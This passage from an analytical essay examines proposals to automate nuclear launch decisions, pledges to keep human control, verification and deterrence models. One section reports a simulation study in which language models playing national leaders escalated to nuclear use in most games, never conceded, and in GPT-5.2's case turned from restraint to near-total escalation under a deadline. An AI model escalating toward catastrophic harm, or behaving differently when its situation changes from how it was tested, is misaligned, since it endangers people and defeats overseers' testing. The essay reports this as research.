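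Lowther and McGiffin disagree about the United States. Besides hypersonic weapons, they worry about stealthy cruise missiles, which Russia already has and can launch from aircraft, ships, submarines or trucks along paths that are hard to track. Such missiles might reach American leaders with almost no warning. A secure submarine force doesn't fully answer that danger, because the missiles threaten the people who give the order more than the submarines that would carry it out. But American leaders could also deal with it by making sure someone with authority survives.

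If the United States built an automatic launch system while its submarines remained safe, that would be evidence against the arguments of Horowitz and of Vaddi and McGuire. It would also be evidence against them if a vulnerable state kept a slow, fully human procedure through several crises, although secrecy might make this hard to confirm.

Horowitz's claim also covers only part of the problem, because secure forces do not help a state convince a rival that it is willing to launch, for example when it is trying to frighten NATO away from Estonia. A leader's dislike of tying his hands does apply in this case, but it is also what makes his threat hard to believe.

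### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, gives some idea of how current AI models might behave if they controlled escalation. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

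Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of the games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% as well, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but it was raised to all-out war by the simulation's accidents, which sometimes moved an action up by one to three steps.

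Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model used any of them. The mildest action the models chose was returning to the starting position, which they did about 7% of the time. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use.

The twelve games with a deadline went very differently from the nine without one. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

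| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious. Its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale up to 1,000, a little above the level of nuclear signals. When two copies played each other, neither went beyond signals in 40 turns. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic attack. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a large set of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

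The sample is small. GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. If deadlines had no effect, three wins in six games would all fall in the deadline games one time in twenty. Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

The deadline limited the number of turns, so a side that was losing when it arrived would have lost for good. It did not make the models decide faster on any turn, so it also isn't a test of pressure for speed. The result is closer to what a government might do out of fear when it is losing a war and sees its last chance to act.

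This is more worrying for anyone considering delegation than the high rate of nuclear use. Officials who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have found it restrained, but their 600 successful trials would have been poor evidence of how it would act in a desperate position.

The study can't show how a deployed system would behave. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, so a side could lose by conceding. The game penalised nuclear fighting mainly by weakening both sides' forces. The instructions gave one leader a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. No humans played under the same rules for comparison, and the models' choices took effect without a person's approval. The models also never had to decide whether to delegate a decision to a machine.

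Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that new versions would soon replace these three, as they since have. Two 2024 studies he cites had already found aggressive tendencies in older models, one of them by comparing models with human national security experts. Testing newer models under rules that punished both sides heavily for nuclear war would help show whether the refusal to concede came from the game or from the models' own tendencies.

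### What armed forces use AI for now

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. When War on the Rocks asked them in 2026 how far its use there had gone, they answered that it was "clearly taking a back seat" for the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their main example from recent fighting was Iran, where the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning.

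Those tasks come before the decision to escalate and can shape it. An analyst's software influences which targets a commander hears about, and faster planning may leave less time to argue over a plan. Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources that disagreed, and they might miss such a disagreement if one program combined all the sources into a single assessment. But Scharre and Depp describe AI as assisting the people who decide, and nothing in their account suggests that software chose whether to escalate against Iran. Their assessment would be out of date if the Pentagon began to fund software that could order a launch.

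McGuire supports wider use of AI than they do, throughout nuclear command and especially in early warning, but he too thinks the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He recalls that when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States should rule out AI for that decision, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would use AI for it. This is one man's memory from before the latest advances, but it does not suggest that the officials felt strong pressure to automate. In *PONI Live Debate*, from the American research institute CSIS, even the speaker who argued for AI across almost the whole nuclear command system excluded automatic release of weapons with no person on the loop.

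There is evidence of pressure for speed in conventional war and the work that supports it, but little sign so far that this pressure has reached nuclear launch decisions. There is less evidence of pressure to automate for credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that states may be tempted to automate in order to coerce, but their evidence concerns how targets would react to such a threat and doesn't show that any government has tried it.

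A state that automated its launch decisions for speed could keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, but a state that did so for credibility would have to tell its rivals. As far as outsiders can tell, no nuclear power today claims that software alone decides its launches. That is fairly good evidence that none is using such a system as a threat, but much weaker evidence that none is building one for speed.

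## Promises to keep human control, and whether they can be trusted

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. No international court could enforce these promises. Some are worded so loosely that they would allow a system like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate after its leaders had lost contact.

### From the 2022 statements to Shenzhen

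In the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that none of the five officially recognised nuclear powers had made this government policy before. Britain and France followed the same year, promising that people would stay in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

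A later president can replace a posture review but would need Congress to change a statute. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring a positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty for violating this policy. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

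In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked towards this for about two years. Vaddi considered it a win that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. The statement is also narrower than the 2022 promises because it covers the decision but not the warnings and analysis that inform it.

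On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, but the resolution is not legally binding. It also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

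None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons most of them gave. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to command systems, and China's reasons for abstaining were similar. Pakistan thought the text covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.

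These votes are weak evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, since the three Western powers had already promised human control in their own statements. The United States was also turning against UN rules on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a broader resolution it had supported a year earlier, because it feared "a global governance regime". Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

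In October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, 2026). He called this a principle that India supports, but did not describe any procedure for putting it into practice.

The following month, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States came close to discussing a joint promise. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, officials from the three countries spent weeks on an agenda that included limits on AI in nuclear command, according to Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post. The Korean journalist 최 adds in *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율* that they considered a ban on using AI for cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command. Both articles report that Russia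 was wary of formal limits because they could restrict its military freedom.

The declaration the three leaders issued on 19 November was much vaguer. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. President Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither that account nor Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* mentions any commitment on AI.

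The only reported promise on AI came from President Donald Trump's separate meeting with Xi. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that people should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's term for AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. In 2024 the two governments had at least published the same sentence. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained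 how the understanding would work.

### What "human control" would allow

A promise of human control can mean that a person decides on each launch, can interrupt one, or wrote the rules beforehand. Perimeter, as Soviet officers described it, needed a leader to switch it on and a duty officer to launch. A more automated version would launch without the officer once a leader had switched it on. The table gives a plausible reading of how each promise would apply to the two designs.

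| Promise | What it covers | Perimeter with a duty officer | Perimeter with no officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Every critical action that informs or carries out the president's decision | Doubtful | Forbidden |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Every critical action that informs or carries out a sovereign decision | Doubtful | Forbidden |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Arguable |
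| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Control and oversight of all command systems | Probably allowed | Hard to defend |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Arguable |
| American account of Shenzhen, 2026 | AI acting by itself in major military actions | Allowed | Forbidden only if it uses AI |

The "arguable" entries depend on whether switching the machine on counts as deciding to use the weapons. A government could claim that it does, because a person chose to activate the machine knowing what would set it off. The 2022 wording makes this claim much harder to defend, because it also requires a person to take part in carrying out the decision. It would also rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States, in which software authorises a response the president chose in advance.

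Promises that mention only AI may also leave out machines that launch by fixed rules. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems trained on large amounts of data, which would exclude Perimeter, since Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as hard-coded and rules-based. The first demand in resolution 80/23 avoids the problem by covering every command system.

The 2024 wording also doesn't settle whether the power to interrupt is enough. A person with three minutes to stop an automatic launch has some control, but in the earlier model about 40% of false alarms would still be unresolved when that time ran out.

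### When a state would keep its promise

A state that promises to keep its veto gives up a way of making its threats more believable. In the two-by-two game described earlier, each state gained 3 by removing its veto whatever the other did, so a bare promise would not hold if the two states met only once. Repeated crises can change this. Suppose that both keep their vetoes and get 0 in every crisis. If one of them breaks the promise, it gets 3 this time, but its rival then removes its own veto and both get −4 in every later crisis. Let δ be the weight a state gives to each crisis relative to the one before it. Breaking the promise is then worth

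3 − 4δ / (1 − δ)

which is below zero when δ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A state that cares about the next crisis at least half as much as the present one will keep its promise. A leader who expects to lose power along with the present war may hardly care about the next crisis, and such a leader also has the strongest motive to automate.

A state gives up nothing by promising to keep human control if the expected accidents would do more harm than the concession is worth, because it would keep its veto anyway. China and India also give up little, because they say they will use nuclear weapons only to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when few rivals would count on restraint. Russia relies more on threatening to use nuclear weapons first, which may be one reason for its caution before Shenzhen. But the United States, Britain and France also keep the option of first use, and they made the most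 detailed promises.

### Seeing whether a rival has kept its word

The threat that the other side will withdraw its own promise deters a breach only if someone would notice the breach. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see the software that controls them. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. Even an inspector who had read the launch program could not know whether it was changed the next day.

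A promise to keep human control is easier to verify if the state automates to frighten its rivals, because it then has to announce the automated system, publicly breaking its promise. States could also explicitly promise never to claim that a machine controls their launches. Rivals could check this promise by monitoring what the state says, and it would cover bluffs as well as real systems. It would not stop a government from hinting at automation or from secretly building a system to survive a decapitation strike.

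Engineering could make a secret breach slower. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru lists several measures, though it doesn't name the people who proposed them:

- **One-way data links.** These let intelligence reports into a command centre but carry nothing back. They don't stop a false warning, which travels in the permitted direction.
- **Physically separate launch circuits.** If no wire connects the launch equipment to the network where the analytical software runs, that software can't fire a missile. A person has to carry the order across the gap.
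- **Two-person mechanical keys.** These need two people to act together, so a software fault can't launch a missile by itself. But launch crews check only that an order is authentic, as Major Hering found in 1973. If a computer issued an authentic order, the crew would turn their keys.

The keys therefore show that people carried out the launch, which would meet the principle in the American statute, but they do not show that a person decided on it. To guarantee a human decision, a state would need a similar physical barrier at the point where leaders authorise the launch.

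Inspectors could check wiring more reliably than code, because wiring takes longer to change. If connecting a computer to the launch circuits took six months, inspectors who visited every three months would have a good chance of catching the work. No schedule of visits would help against a software update that took an hour. But no nuclear power is likely to let a rival study its launch circuits, because the rival would learn where to attack them. Inspectors would also have to show that no hidden connection existed, which is as hard as showing that a supposedly irrevocable machine has no hidden override.

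Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a formal treaty among more nuclear powers, in which each signatory also writes the ban into its domestic law. They don't expect this to solve verification, but they think it would make cheating harder and riskier. A domestic law would give engineers and officers grounds to refuse to build the system, and might lead some to report it. That protection is weakest in countries where a leader can ignore the courts, including some of the states most likely to be tempted to cheat.

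They also propose that governments announce in advance the penalties, such as economic sanctions, they would impose on a state caught building an automated launch system. Suppose automation is worth 3 to that state. If it announces the system, a penalty slightly greater than 3 is enough to deter it. If it builds the system secretly and foreign intelligence has a one-in-four chance of finding out, the penalty has to be greater than 12. Sanctions would have little extra effect on a country already under heavy sanctions for invading its neighbour.

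### Proving restraint

Patell and Guest describe several difficulties in reassuring rivals about very powerful AI, and some of these also apply to promises to keep human control of nuclear launch. A later government might break the promise, and the reward for breaking it can grow, as it would for a state that began to lose a war.

A public pledge can bind a leader because he may be blamed for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. There is less reason for doubt when the promise is to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, because a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers the voters too.

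Separate launch circuits would be a partial "foreclosure guarantee", a type of barrier that Patell and Guest consider for binding later leaders. A new president could not automate launches just by giving an order, because the circuits would have to be rewired first. However, this would delay automation only for as long as the rewiring took, and a rival would still need some way to see the circuits.

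Patell and Guest note that reassurance need not be complete. A rival that is unsure whether it faces a threat may need only a little more confidence to refrain from attacking. In the earlier example, a rival attacked a machine because waiting ten years carried an 18% chance of mistaken punishment, while attacking carried a 15% chance of punishment. Evidence that lowered its estimate of the risk of waiting to 14% would make it wait. An imperfect inspection might therefore be worthwhile, even though it could never prove that no automatic launch system existed.

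### Forces that survive an attack

Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces the "surest way" to avoid being caught by automated threats. Submarines at sea, mobile missiles and protected command posts let a state retaliate after an attack while leaving the decision to people.

The benefit depends on what the state wants to deter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its leaders would retaliate after a nuclear attack on their country, if they could. If their forces and command have only a 10% chance of surviving, the attacker faces a 9% chance of punishment, which is below the 17% needed to deter the rival in the first worked example. If the chance of survival is 90%, the chance of punishment rises to 81%, and the state gains little by removing its veto.

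Suppose the same leaders would launch only 5% of the time if an ally were invaded. Even if their forces were certain to survive, the chance of punishment would be only 5%, because the rival doubts their will to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this limit, saying that better forces reduce the incentive to automate "at least for defensive purposes".

Second-strike forces also only partly protect a country from an automated threat. Britain has nuclear-armed submarines, yet its MPs were more willing to abandon Estonia when the threat was automated. The prospect of retaliation can deter a leader from switching the machine on, but it can't deter the machine itself. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore want NATO to rehearse its response to such a threat.

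### Does a pledge invite defiance?

People who want to remove the human veto can object that a pledge of human control leads a rival to expect hesitation. If a state never mentions the subject, a rival cannot be sure that a machine won't launch by itself, and this doubt may help to deter.

How much the pledge weakens deterrence depends on what the rival believed before. Suppose the rival saw a 3% chance that the launch was automatic and, if it was not, a 20% chance that a person would carry out the punishment. This put its estimate of the total chance of punishment at 22.4%. If it believes the pledge, the estimate falls to 20%, which is still enough to deter it. If the rival gave a person only a 15% chance of carrying out the punishment, believing the pledge lowers the total from 17.6% to 15%, and the rival is no longer deterred. The pledge therefore makes a difference only with rivals already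 close to defying the threat, who are most likely to appear in disputes over allies.

Supporters of the pledge can reply that it concerns only who will decide, so a president can promise human control and still promise to retaliate. Most rivals already assume that people control nuclear weapons, so they may learn little from the pledge. It also makes a mistaken launch seem less likely, which gives the rival a better reason to comply. The survey of MPs gives this reply some support, because the MPs saw a 38.5% chance that Putin himself would carry out his threat. That result comes from one sample and one leader with a reputation for ruthlessness, so a rival might expect other leaders to hesitate more.

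### Civil rules that require an override

Some civilian laws also require a human override. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI so that people can oversee it while it is in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some police work. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the AI's output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The developer must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias.

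These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does little to stop owners from removing human override to gain a bargaining advantage, because the EU wrote it to protect people from a machine's mistakes. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a launch computer. Ordinary pricing software is not on the high-risk list either, so a petrol station could still let a program set its prices with no override.

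It could still have that effect in a few places. A bank might want loan applicants to believe that nobody can change the software's decision, so that they stop asking for exceptions. But if the software scores their credit, the bank will need somebody who can overrule it. The bank could tell that person never to do so, and applicants might still give up. However, the Act also requires the bank to give its overseers the authority to do their job, and an order never to use the override would be hard to reconcile with that.
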